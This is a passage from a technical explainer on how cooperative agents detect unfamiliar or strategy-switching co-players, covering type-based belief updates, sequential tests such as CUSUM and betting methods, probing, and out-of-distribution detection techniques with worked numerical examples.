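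For simple behaviour, developers can avoid the problem by covering the range in advance. With nine types that cooperate 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the time, our agent would predict 64% cooperation after the same 20 rounds, expect −0.45 from trusting and stay cautious. Albrecht and Stone's method estimates adjustable numbers inside a type, so it can cover the range without storing a separate copy for each value. They warn that if an early estimate is wrong and the type gives zero probability to something the co-player then does, the type's posterior drops to zero and stays there, even if the agent later finds the right value. They avoid this by replacing zeros with very small probabilities.

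Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, prove that covering the range of possible co-players with types limits the reward an agent can lose. The limit depends on how far the co-player is from the nearest type, how quickly rewards and behaviour change with that distance, and how much the co-player influences what happens next. The guarantee holds only if developers know which features of behaviour can vary and place types closely enough along all of them. A cooperation rate is a single number, but describing how a human driver reacts would take many, and each one multiplies the number of types needed.

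An agent can also count what the co-player does in each situation and use the frequencies as an additional type. Albrecht and colleagues note that if such a model is sure to learn the true behaviour, the set of types eventually stops being critical. Counting works when the agent sees everything the co-player's choices depend on. But according to *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), existing methods fail to learn even an unchanging strategy in small two-player games when the co-player has private information, such as a hand of cards.

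### Following a co-player that changes type

The methods so far mostly assume that the co-player keeps one type throughout. If it switches at random between a type that always plays A and a type that always plays B, each type soon assigns zero probability to an action the co-player has taken. Both posteriors become zero and the formula no longer works.

Albrecht and colleagues examine an alternative that adds the probabilities of the observed actions under each type instead of multiplying them. In the 20-round example, the 90% type scores 13 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1 = 12.4 and the 10% type scores 7.6. The posterior on the 90% type is then only 0.62, so the agent predicts 60% cooperation and stays cautious. It treats the stranger as someone who switches between the two known types, which fits this record well. The drawback is that the posterior would settle at 0.82 even if the co-player really were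 the 90% type.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a different method, called fixed share, in its agent TALENTS. A neural network learns to predict the actions of many training partners, and the developers group the strategies it finds into clusters. During play, the agent keeps a weight for each cluster and lowers it when the cluster predicts the partner's last action badly. It then takes a small fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among all the clusters, so that no weight falls to zero and the agent can return to a cluster it had almost ruled out. It plays the response it learned for the cluster with the largest weight.

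TALENTS scored highest in three of four kitchens when it played a version of Overcooked with new partners. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without the sharing step failed to adjust and scored lower in the second half. TALENTS also scored significantly higher than two other agents in a study with 119 people. The researchers caution that it generalises only to partners who behave like those in its training data.

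Fixed share guarantees that, over T steps with N clusters, the agent's total loss exceeds that of the best sequence of m clusters, chosen with hindsight, by at most an amount proportional to √(T(m ln N + m ln(T/m))). If m stays the same, the excess per step shrinks towards zero as T grows. The researchers conclude that with a truly new partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest strategy from training. But the losses in their algorithm measure how badly each cluster predicted the partner's actions, so the guarantee limits prediction errors and does not directly apply to reward.

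Even if the conclusion held, it would not protect our agent in the 20-round game. With α at 5% and a learning rate of 1, two defections in a row after a run of cooperation would make the agent cautious, but a single cooperation would make it trust again, so it would still trust in most rounds. The closest known strategy is the 90% type, and the best response to that type is to trust, which earns −0.25 per round against this co-player. The other type predicts this co-player far worse, but the best response to it is caution, which earns +1.

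## How can an agent test whether its model of a co-player is wrong?

In the 20-round game, our agent could have tested the 90% type by calculating how often a true 90% cooperator defects at least seven times. The probability is 0.0024, or about one in 400 encounters. The 10% type fits even worse, since it would cooperate at least 13 times in only about four encounters in a billion. The agent would therefore have had good grounds to reject both types, which are the only ones in its model.

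This is a hypothesis test, and 0.0024 is its p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model is right. The agent picks a significance level in advance, say 1%, and rejects the model if p is lower. To call a co-player unfamiliar, the agent has to reject every type it knows. If the co-player is familiar, one of those types is the true one, and the agent rejects that type at most 1% of the time, so knowing more types doesn't raise the false alarm rate.

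The agent may not need to change its behaviour when the test rejects its model. If it assumes that a co-player cooperates 90% of the time and the true rate is 80%, the test will usually reject that assumption after 200 rounds, but trusting the co-player is still the better choice.

Counting defections also misses patterns in their order. A co-player that repeatedly cooperates nine times and then defects once has exactly the expected defection rate, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict every move. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) therefore checks both whether the frequencies match the expected policy and whether each action is independent of earlier ones. In a public dataset of people playing rock-paper-scissors, 61% of the players were consistent with choosing each option independently a third of the time. This doesn't show that they actually played this way, because the test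 can miss a pattern in a short record.

### Comparing real actions with imagined ones

Most types are more complicated than a fixed cooperation rate. Their predictions change with the history, so the agent has no single frequency to check. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, describe a general test, which they first presented in 2015. It works with any type that gives action probabilities:

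1. After each round, the agent adds the co-player's real action to a list. It also samples an imagined action from the probabilities that the type gave for that round, and adds it to a second list. It builds a further 50 or so imagined lists in the same way.
2. It scores the real list and the second list by how well they fit the type's predictions.
3. It subtracts the imagined score from the real score after every round, and averages these differences over the encounter so far.
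4. It repeats the calculation with each of the further lists in place of the real one. This shows how large a difference chance alone produces when the type is right. The agent then checks whether the real difference is unusual by comparison.

One scoring rule divides the probability of the chosen action by the probability of the most likely action, then averages the result over the rounds. If the model predicts cooperation with 90% probability, each cooperation scores 1 and each defection scores 1/9. The co-player's actual record of 13 cooperations and seven defections therefore scores 0.69, while a typical 20-round record under the model, with two defections, scores 0.91.

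Finally, the agent fits a skew-normal curve (a bell curve that can lean to one side) to the differences from the imagined lists, because these differences are often lopsided early in an encounter and an ordinary bell curve fits them badly. The p-value is the height of the curve at the real difference, divided by its height at the peak. This is a shortcut, since a p-value normally measures the area in the tail. If the bell curve is symmetrical, a ratio below 0.01 means the real difference is more than three standard deviations from the centre. Only about 0.24% of chance results fall that far out, so the test is then stricter than its nominal 1% level.

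Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on co-players that ignore the history and follow a long sequence of random action probabilities. They ran 1,000 encounters of 10,000 steps each, giving the agent the correct model in half and a wrong one in the rest. With a good scoring rule, the test was right at nearly every step, whether the co-player had two, ten or twenty actions. A rule that only compared overall frequencies did very badly with wrong models, because all these random policies use each action about equally often in the long run. Adding either of the other two rules fixed this, though one combination took much longer to reject a wrong model when there were many actions.

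The next experiment used co-players that respond to the agent, in 78 games with two players and two actions each. The test was still generally good at accepting correct models but gave mixed results on wrong ones, because the agent's own play might never lead to a situation in which the model and the co-player differed. When the agent acted at random instead, it saw more of the co-player's policy and rejected wrong models significantly more often. The improvement was largest for co-players built as decision trees. For neural networks, accuracy stayed fairly low, partly because two different networks can have almost the same action probabilities, in which case confusing them probably does the agent little harm.

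These accuracies are averages over 10,000 steps, so a test that is wrong for the first 200 steps and right afterwards still scores 98%. They are a poor guide to how well the test would do in an encounter of 20 rounds. They also understate the seriousness of false alarms, since a brief one hardly changes the average but might make an agent abandon a good partner.

### Checking after every round

Testing after every round lets an agent detect a wrong model sooner, but it also raises the false alarm rate. Suppose the agent's model is that its co-player cooperates with 90% probability in each round, and the agent tests this at the 5% level by counting defections. If it tests only once, after round 20, it rejects the model at five or more defections, and its false alarm rate is 4.3%. If it tests after every round, it also rejects the model at a second defection by round 3, a third by round 8 or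 a fourth by round 14. It then rejects a correct model in about 9% of encounters, although each separate test keeps to the 5% level.

The false-positive rate rises more slowly than it would with independent checks, because successive tests share most of their data, but it keeps rising. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that it can reach 100% if the data never run out. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), checking ordinary p-values after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500, in simulated survey experiments with no real effect produced far more than the nominal 5% of false positives.

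Another method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which dates from the 1950s and detects when a process has changed. It needs a specific alternative to the model, so suppose our agent tests the 90% type against a co-player that cooperates 65% of the time. After each action, the agent divides the action's probability under the alternative by its probability under the model, then adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. A cooperation adds ln(0.65/0.90) = −0.325, and a defection adds ln(0.35/0.10) = +1.253. The agent resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold, here 3.

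The agent can also bet against its model. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it by 0.65/0.90 = 0.722 after each cooperation and by 0.35/0.10 = 3.5 after each defection. If the co-player is the 90% type, the bet is fair, because the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 0.722 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 1. Ville's inequality guarantees that repeated fair bets have at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. An agent that raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the encounter lasts and however often it checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calls this family of methods the most technically novel development in its field over the past decade.

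The two methods use the same ratios, but betting has no reset. The table shows both methods applied to the 20 rounds, assuming the seven defections are evenly spread.

| Round of defection | CUSUM total | Money from betting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 2.46 | 8.4 |
| 11 | 3.06 (alarm) | 15.4 |
| 14 | 3.66 | 28.1 (alarm) |
| 17 | 4.26 | 51.3 |
| 20 | 4.86 | 93.6 |

CUSUM is faster here, but it doesn't limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. With a true 90% cooperator, the total falls by an average of 0.168 per round, but an unlucky run of defections will eventually push it over the threshold. At a threshold of 3, this takes about 185 rounds on average. That may be acceptable in encounters of 20 rounds but not 2,000.

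The reset matters when a co-player behaves well at first. Suppose all 13 cooperations come before the seven defections. CUSUM stays at zero during the cooperations and raises an alarm at the third defection. The bettor has only 0.0145 units left when the defections begin, so it needs six of them to reach 20. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) explains that, for detecting a change at an unknown time, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms. When false alarms are rare, this delay is roughly the logarithm of the time between them divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence each round provides. In our example the divergence is 0.227 per round, so halving the frequency of false alarms adds about three rounds to the delay. The optimality result assumes that the agent knows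 the co-player's policy both before and after the change.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the betting method to policies whose action probabilities depend on the current state of the game. They prove a limit on the average delay in detecting a co-player that departs from the model in a fixed way from the start. In our example, this limit is about 19 rounds. In a small soccer game on a grid, they mixed an expert policy with a more timid one and found that the delay grew with the inverse square of the share of timid play, so a departure half as large took about four times as long to detect.

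Our agent wouldn't know in advance that 65% is the right alternative. Gauthier and colleagues remove the need to know this by splitting the initial stake among many alternatives and adding up the winnings. If our agent splits its stake evenly among all fixed cooperation rates, the result is the same as comparing the fixed-rate "none of these" type with the 90% type. The agent then has 24 units after the 20 rounds and raises the alarm in round 20 instead of round 14. The guarantee on false alarms still holds. Unlike the Bayesian version, this test needs no prior probability that the co-player is a stranger, but how the agent splits its stake still determines which strangers it notices quickly.

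If a test keeps a running total, a co-player can exploit it by behaving well until it has built up credit. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree on a randomised policy, test whether the others keep to it, and punish them permanently if the test fails. Its version of the betting test limits false punishments over an unlimited game, but the proof that this deters cheating covers only deviations that stay the same from round to round. The paper also proposes testing each batch of rounds separately, which handles deviations of any kind. With batches of ten, a co-player that cooperated 13 times and then defected seven times would have all its defections in the second batch. A 90% cooperator would defect seven or more times in only about nine batches in a million. But every batch could raise a false alarm, and the method sets no overall limit on false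 alarms.

### Detecting a switch of strategy

When a co-player switches from one known type to another, the agent's old belief delays its recognition of the change. Suppose a co-player of the type that cooperates 90% of the time cooperates in 18 of 20 rounds, then switches to the 10% type. The odds in favour of the 90% type are then 9¹⁶ to 1, and it takes about another 20 rounds of evidence to bring them back to even. After 200 rounds at the same rate of cooperation, it would take about 200. Mirsky and colleagues point to change-point detection as a remedy, in which the agent looks for the moment of the switch and discards the evidence from before it.

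Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, train an image-recognition network to detect when a co-player switches from one type to another. Its input is a grid with a row for each type and a column for each recent step. Each cell holds the probability that the type would take the action observed at that step. Drawn as an image, the grid shows a bright line along the row of the current type, and the line jumps to another row when the type changes. The network learns to find the jump and identify the types before and after it.

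The test was a game where two hunters must catch the same one of several stationary prey. The co-player's type is the prey it is heading for, which can change during the hunt. The network's accuracy fell from 88% with a window of 20 steps to 72% with 16, 53% with 14 and 22% with 10. The network checks for a change in the middle of its window, so with 20 steps the agent learns of a switch about ten steps late. Even so, the 20-step version helped the team finish sooner when the co-player switched, and did no harm when the co-player never switched. With 14 or 10 steps, the team was slower than it was with an agent that ignored possible switches.

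*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method that doesn't need to store past actions. The agent, OPS-DeMo, keeps a running error for each known policy. Each action the co-player takes adds 1 − p to a policy's error, where p is the probability that policy gave the action. At each step the agent also subtracts an allowance for ordinary randomness, set between the error it would expect if the co-player were following the policy and the error it would expect otherwise. The error can't fall below zero or rise above a threshold. When the error for the policy the agent currently assumes the co-player is following reaches the threshold, the agent switches to the known policy with the lowest error.

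Under the 90% type, each cooperation adds 0.1 to the running error and each defection adds 0.9, before an allowance is subtracted. In one of the settings that Mridul and colleagues tried, the allowance is 0.212, so the error falls by 0.112 after a cooperation and rises by 0.688 after a defection, much like a CUSUM total. With our 65% cooperator, it rises by 0.168 per round on average. A co-player that always cooperates isn't the 90% type either, but it will never trigger an alarm. The method also can't reject a type that chooses between two actions with equal probability, because every action adds 0.5 and the allowance is also 0.5, so the running error never changes.

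In a game where two hunters must catch two prey and one hunter changes its target every 100 steps, OPS-DeMo earned an average reward of 90.0, compared with 60.1 for an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison somewhat favours OPS-DeMo, because the other agent based its actions only on the current state of the game and had no memory of what its partner had done.

Both detectors rely on the assumption that the co-player switches to a known type or policy. With six known types, Ravula and colleagues' network has 31 possible outputs, one for each switch from one type to another and one for no switch, so it cannot report a switch to an unknown type. OPS-DeMo always picks the known policy with the lowest error, even if every known policy fits badly. It could be adapted to detect unknown policies, since with our 65% cooperator the running errors of both known types would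 tend to rise to the threshold. Mridul and colleagues leave detecting unforeseen policies to future work.

Some older methods learn a new model when the known ones fail. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe one called MDP-CL, which compares its current model of the opponent with one learned from more recent play. If the two differ too much, it discards both and starts learning again. Such methods require the opponent to keep the same strategy long enough for the agent to learn it. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), an agent needed several episodes to judge how cooperative its opponent was, and its accuracy fell when the opponent changed more quickly. The opponent might have changed again before the agent had adjusted.

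### Probing the co-player

All these tests use only the evidence that the agent's normal play produces. An agent can also probe, by choosing an action because different co-players would respond to it differently. Probing is useful only if the result could change what the agent does next. In the earlier matching game, picking the second action once would distinguish the copier from the teammate that always picks the first action. But the agent would lose a point or two for no benefit, because it already gets the maximum score with either teammate by sticking to the first action.

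Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, found that agents can learn to probe without an explicit reward for it. They first train a set of partners by self-play and group them by convention, according to which partners score well together. They then train a second set of partners that can each adapt to some conventions but not all. Finally, they train an agent with both sets. When this agent meets a partner that is using a poor convention, it can't immediately tell whether the partner would follow it to a better one. It learns to try the better convention for a few steps and to switch to the partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow.

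In the simplest game, two players earn points by choosing the same action in each of 20 rounds, and some actions are worth more than others. When the partner always chose the least valuable action, most other agents switched to it after one to three rounds, while the ConventionPlay agent took three to six. In games where the conventions differed in value, Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10–50% with adaptable partners and losses of 0–5% with fixed ones. The losses were sometimes larger, as in one version of a game about assembling a product, where the agent scored 74.3 with fixed partners and the best alternative scored 81.3.

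The largest gains came in the assembly game. When each way of assembling the product had a different value, the agent scored 53.7 with one set of adaptable partners, while no other method scored more than 14.5. The other agents often got stuck because each player kept waiting for the other to commit. Much of the benefit therefore came from taking the lead rather than from learning about the partner. The agent was also finding out which of the conventions it knew its partner could follow, not whether the partner was unfamiliar.

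A failed probe in these games loses the agent a few points, but on a road, edging forward to see whether another car gives way could cause a collision. Probing can also change the co-player, as with the two types that may turn permanently hostile after a single defection. Acting at random helped Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test, but it is an especially crude way to probe because it gives up the reward from sensible play and still may not reach the situations that matter. They mention an earlier method that explores more systematically, but it takes a lot of computation and works only for restricted kinds of models, such as simple deterministic machines.

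### The limit on every test

No test's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by more than the total variation distance between the distribution of histories that the known type would produce and the distribution that the actual co-player produces. Total variation distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same history. The limit holds because "this history triggers an alarm" is itself an event. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a textbook, shows that a test based on the ratio of the history's probabilities under the two distributions reaches the limit.

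The distance between the 90% cooperator and the 65% cooperator is 0.25 after one round, 0.49 after five and 0.84 after 20. The best test after 20 rounds flags any co-player that has defected at least five times. It detects 88.2% of the 65% cooperators and wrongly flags 4.3% of the 90% cooperators, a difference of 83.9 percentage points. No analysis of the same 20 actions can achieve a larger difference.

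The distance can grow quickly if the co-player stops doing something that the known type often does. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) analyses such a case to calculate how many sampled outputs are needed to detect that a provider has changed the language model behind its service. If the original model gives each of two answers half the time and the new one always gives the first, the distance is 0.97 after five samples.

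A careful adversary can keep the distance between its behaviour and a known type's small. Suppose it follows the type except for a 1% chance in each round of doing something else. Over 20 rounds, there is only an 18% chance that it departs from the type at all, so the distance is at most 0.18. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate can then catch at most 23% of such adversaries. If a single departure can do serious harm, as when a car swerves into another lane, most of the adversaries that do harm may do it before the detector raises an alarm.

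The histories include our agent's own actions, so a probe can increase the distance by leading to situations where the two policies differ. Evidence from outside the encounter, such as proof of which company's software a car is running, can also help. But the distance is zero if the co-player has so far followed exactly the policy of a known type and would have done so whatever probe the agent tried. Any test of its behaviour will then flag it exactly as often as it flags a partner of that type.

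## Which methods for spotting unknown classes and anomalies carry over to co-players?

The tests above need types that give a probability for every action. Many agents instead have only a neural network trained with a set of partners, and perhaps a record of those games. Computer vision researchers have long worked on a similar problem, because image classifiers are also shown objects that were missing from their training data. Their methods give each input an anomaly score, and most accept any list of numbers as input.

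For a co-player, developers first have to decide what the list describes. It could describe a single action and the situation it occurred in, which allows an alarm after one step but reveals little about the co-player's policy. It could summarise a whole history, for example by the average gap a driver keeps. It could also be an embedding, a list of numbers that a network has learned to compute from a partner's behaviour, as in POAM, or the activations inside the agent's own policy network, from which Zhang and colleagues could read a partner's skill. No method can detect a difference that the list leaves out. For example, a network that learned to tell aggressive drivers from cautious ones may ignore indicator lights, in which case its embedding can't reveal a driver who always signals the wrong way.

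### Why a classifier always picks a known class

Suppose a classifier sorts drivers into two known types by the time gap they leave to the car in front. In its training data, aggressive drivers left 0.5 to 1 second and cautious drivers left 2 to 3 seconds, so it sets the boundary at 1.5 seconds and labels every longer gap cautious. A car that stays nine seconds behind, perhaps because its sensors are failing, also counts as cautious. Many classifiers assign higher confidence to cases farther from the boundary, so this one may give the nine-second car a higher confidence score than any cautious driver in its training data.

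Scheirer and colleagues attribute such errors to the way an ordinary classifier divides all possible inputs among the classes it knows. In their example, a boundary separates dogs from frogs and birds, but nothing limits how far the dog side extends, so the classifier labels a raccoon as a dog. Collecting examples from unknown classes to form one extra class only partly solves the problem because, as Scheirer and colleagues point out, those examples have little in common.

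Their measure is open space risk, the share of the region labelled as a class that lies far from that class's training examples. If gaps can run from 0 to 10 seconds, the cautious region covers 8.5 seconds, but only one second of it contained training examples, so the open space risk is 7.5/8.5, or 88%. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) gives a version for several classes, which counts the open space labelled as any of them. In this example, that open space covers 8.5 of the 10 seconds, or 85%.

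Adding a second boundary at 3.5 seconds, beyond which the classifier answers "unknown", would cut the risk for the cautious class to 50%. Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-set machine adds a second boundary in this way. Moving the boundaries closer together reduces the risk further but rejects more drivers who really are cautious. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the classifier with the lowest sum of open space risk and error on known data, with the error weighted by a constant.

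They also define a problem's openness as 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + classes to recognise)). If an agent knows 10 types, has to recognise those 10 and meets 30 types in all, the openness is 29%. If it meets 190, the openness is 68%. Both figures depend on being able to count the types, but policies can differ by any amount, so the measure suits image collections better than co-players.

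The simplest remedy is to reject an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low. Researchers still use this as a baseline, but it would miss the nine-second car. OpenMax, a method from 2016, uses the scores a network computes before converting them into probabilities. For each known class, it stores the average scores of correctly classified training examples, and how far the most unusual examples are from that average. If a new input is unusually far from its class's average, OpenMax moves part of the class's score to an extra "unknown" class.

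Suppose the network gives the nine-second car a score of 5 for cautious and 1 for aggressive, which would normally mean a 98% probability of cautious. If OpenMax moves 90% of the cautious score to unknown, the scores become 0.5 for cautious, 1 for aggressive and 4.5 for unknown, and the probability of unknown is 95%. The same step could follow any network that sorts partners into types. It works only if strangers produce unusual patterns of scores, and the driver with the wrong indicator might not produce one.

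### Distance from known co-players

An agent can also measure directly how far a co-player is from those it knows. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for how much each feature normally varies and how features vary together. Its square is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of features for the new co-player, μ is the average list for familiar ones, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary and how they are correlated.

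Suppose familiar drivers average 10 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2, and leave an average gap of 15 metres, with a standard deviation of 3. Faster drivers tend to leave longer gaps, with a correlation of 0.8. Two new cars both drive at 12 metres per second, but one leaves a gap of 18 metres and the other a gap of 12. Each car is one standard deviation from the average on both features. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.1 for the car with the longer gap and 10 for the car with the shorter one, because familiar drivers rarely combine a high speed with a short gap. If the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, only about one familiar driver in 150 would have a squared distance of 10 or more.

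With several known types, the agent can calculate the distance to each and use the smallest. Measuring the distance to a single average of all types can be misleading. For example, if the agent has met only very aggressive and very cautious drivers, their average might be a moderate driver. A moderate driver would then get the lowest possible anomaly score, even though the agent has never met one.

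### When a stranger looks more likely than a known partner

A density model is more flexible. It learns how probable different inputs are, and the detector treats improbable ones as anomalies. But Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that such a model can rate unfamiliar inputs as more probable than familiar ones. They trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower figure means the model assigns the image a higher probability. Two other kinds of model made the same mistake, but a model trained on house numbers didn't rate animals and vehicles as more likely.

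The same thing can happen with co-players. Suppose the agent knows only the type that cooperates 90% of the time and meets a stranger who always cooperates. After 100 rounds, the stranger's record is about 3.5 billion times as probable under the 90% type as any particular record with ten defections, the average for that type. A detector that flags improbable records would never flag this stranger. Yet a true 90% cooperator would go 100 rounds without defecting in only about one encounter in 38,000.

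*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) explains the failure with a formula from earlier work. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) The average negative log-probability that a model gives to data from any source equals the source's entropy (its unpredictability) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source and the model. The 90% cooperator has an entropy of 0.325 per round and a divergence of zero, while the stranger has an entropy of zero and a divergence of 0.105. The stranger fits the model worse, but it is so predictable that its record looks more likely. House numbers are likewise simpler than photographs of animals.

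A typicality test flags inputs whose probability is either unusually high or unusually low. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) compared the probabilities of new inputs with those of the training data, and caught several cases that the simpler method had missed. Such a test can flag the stranger who always cooperates, because that stranger defects too rarely. But a stranger's behaviour can also have a typical probability, as with the co-player that defects every tenth round, and the test would then miss it.

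A review chapter, *Machine Learning* (2025), notes that even a perfect density model doesn't guarantee good anomaly detection. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists at least five kinds of correction and criticises them all for reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers. It proposes keeping the responses of all parts of the model and judging inputs in batches.

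Kim and Yoon's remedy adds random noise to each input before scoring it, with more noise for inputs that look less like stored training examples. The noise makes strange inputs less predictable, so the model rates them as less likely. This corrected the ranking in ten pairs of datasets, including some where the ordinary method gives an AUC below 0.1, far worse than chance. It worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the model only the noise. In that version, all the information about the image comes from comparing it with stored examples, so the remedy is really a distance method. To use it on co-players, developers would need a good measure of how similar two co-players are, and they could then use that measure without the density model.

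### Reconstruction errors and disagreement

Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Developers train it only on familiar data, and the anomaly score is the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version. For a co-player, the input could be its last 20 actions together with the situations it faced. The method works only if the network rebuilds unfamiliar patterns worse than familiar ones. This can fail because a powerful autoencoder can learn to copy almost anything, and simple behaviour, such as standing still, is easy to rebuild even if it wasn't in the training data.

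Ensemble methods train several networks on different samples of the same data and use their disagreement as the anomaly score. Suppose five networks that have learned from similar situations predict whether another car will yield, and their probabilities are 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. The variance is only 0.0002, so the detector raises no alarm. If the car then refuses to yield, there is still no alarm, because the score depends only on the predictions. Disagreement can therefore reveal an unfamiliar situation, but it misses a co-player that responds in an unfamiliar way to a familiar situation.

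To catch the refusal, the agent has to compare its predictions with what happens. A detector from 2023, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), combines the two ideas. Each network in an ensemble samples several predictions of the environment's next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The score is the squared distance between the real next state and the closest prediction from any network, so it is high only when every prediction is far off. The next state includes the results of other agents' moves, so the score can respond to a strange co-player without an explicit model of co-players.

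### Turning a score into a false alarm rate

None of these scores directly gives the chance that a familiar co-player would score as high. The figure of one in 150 in the Mahalanobis example relied on a bell-shaped distribution, which real drivers may not follow. Conformal methods replace this assumption with data. Developers set aside some encounters with familiar co-players, which they don't use to build the detector, and calculate the score for each. For a new co-player, the p-value is

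p = (1 + number of set-aside scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of set-aside encounters. Suppose there are 99 of them, and two have a squared distance of 10 or more. The car that closed in at speed then has a p-value of 3/100, or 0.03, and an agent that flags everything up to 0.05 would flag it. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with only 19 set-aside encounters the agent could never reject a co-player at the 1% level.

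This works with any of the scores above. A bad score catches few strangers, but the false alarm rate is still at most 5%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that this limit applies to the average false alarm rate over all the sets of encounters that developers might have collected. With 99 encounters, roughly one set in ten will give a detector whose real false alarm rate is above 8%. The paper offers stricter p-values that hold for, say, 90% of such sets, but these can miss more strangers.

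The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that all orderings of the set-aside and new data are equally probable. Successive actions in one encounter generally break this assumption, since a car that is braking now will probably still be braking a tenth of a second later. Whole encounters can satisfy it if familiar co-players turn up at random and the agent's own policy stays the same. Developers can therefore give each encounter a single score, such as the largest prediction error at any step. The agent can then raise the alarm as soon as one error passes the threshold, and the 5% limit still covers the whole encounter.

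Combining p-values from separate actions is riskier. Bates and colleagues prove that with Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, a nominal 5% error rate can rise to 20.5% if there are three times as many new data points as set-aside ones. The error rate can rise even when all the data points are independent, because the p-values all depend on the same set-aside data.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software library, reports that a growing number of extensions relax the exchangeability assumption. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) weights the reference scores differently so that the threshold can adapt as a signal changes. This suits a sensor that slowly warms up, but a co-player that changes its behaviour slowly enough might shift the threshold along with it. *From Actions to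 Understanding* (2026) applies conformal detection to individual steps taken by language-model agents, to distinguish those typical of success from those typical of failure. Its limit on false alarms assumes independent data, but the steps of a single task are unlikely to be independent.

A detector can miss a very large change even when its p-values are valid. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, simulates two quantities that both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The detector scores how well the first predicts the second. When both averages move to 2, the evidence of a change quickly becomes overwhelming. When they move to 20 and 10, the new data don't overlap with the old at all, but the p-values look exactly as before, because the second quantity still follows the original rule of rising, on average, by half a unit for each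 unit of the first.

For a co-player, the first quantity could be the situation and the second its response. The detector would then miss a driver who is far faster than any known driver but whose gaps grow with speed in the usual way. Hallberg Szabadváry notes that the predictions remain just as accurate after such a change, so the agent could still anticipate this driver's gaps. The speed might still matter, since a crash would be much worse. The Mahalanobis distance catches this change, and a detector could use both scores. Someone who knew the scores in advance might still find a change that neither picks up.

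### What no detector can learn

All these methods learn only from familiar data, so each relies on some assumption about what unfamiliar data is like. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that such an assumption is unavoidable. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, can get as close as desired to the lowest error that any detector of the same kind could achieve, whatever the unknown class is. No algorithm can do this without restrictions on the unknown class, and the same holds when performance is measured by AUC instead of error.

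For example, suppose familiar drivers leave gaps of between 1 and 3 seconds. If strangers always leave about 1.5 seconds, the best detector flags gaps close to 1.5, though it also raises some false alarms. If strangers always leave about 2.5 seconds, it flags gaps close to 2.5. The training data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that learns only from those data cannot tell which rule is better.

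In this example, strangers behave in ways that familiar drivers sometimes do. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can still be unlearnable without this overlap. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and behaviour that falls in a gap could come from a stranger or from a familiar co-player that the agent happened not to meet. Detection becomes learnable if strangers' behaviour is always at least some fixed distance from anything a familiar co-player could do. It is also learnable if the two groups don't overlap and the probabilities of either change smoothly from one behaviour to the next. If the range of familiar behaviour also has a known limit, developers can work out in advance how many examples they need.

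Fang and colleagues find another exception for ordinary neural networks. If strangers and familiar co-players never produce the same input, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. A 20-round game with two actions has a finite number of possible records of a co-player's moves (1,048,576), but the exception doesn't apply, because a co-player that cooperates 90% of the time can produce any record that another co-player can, even if only rarely.

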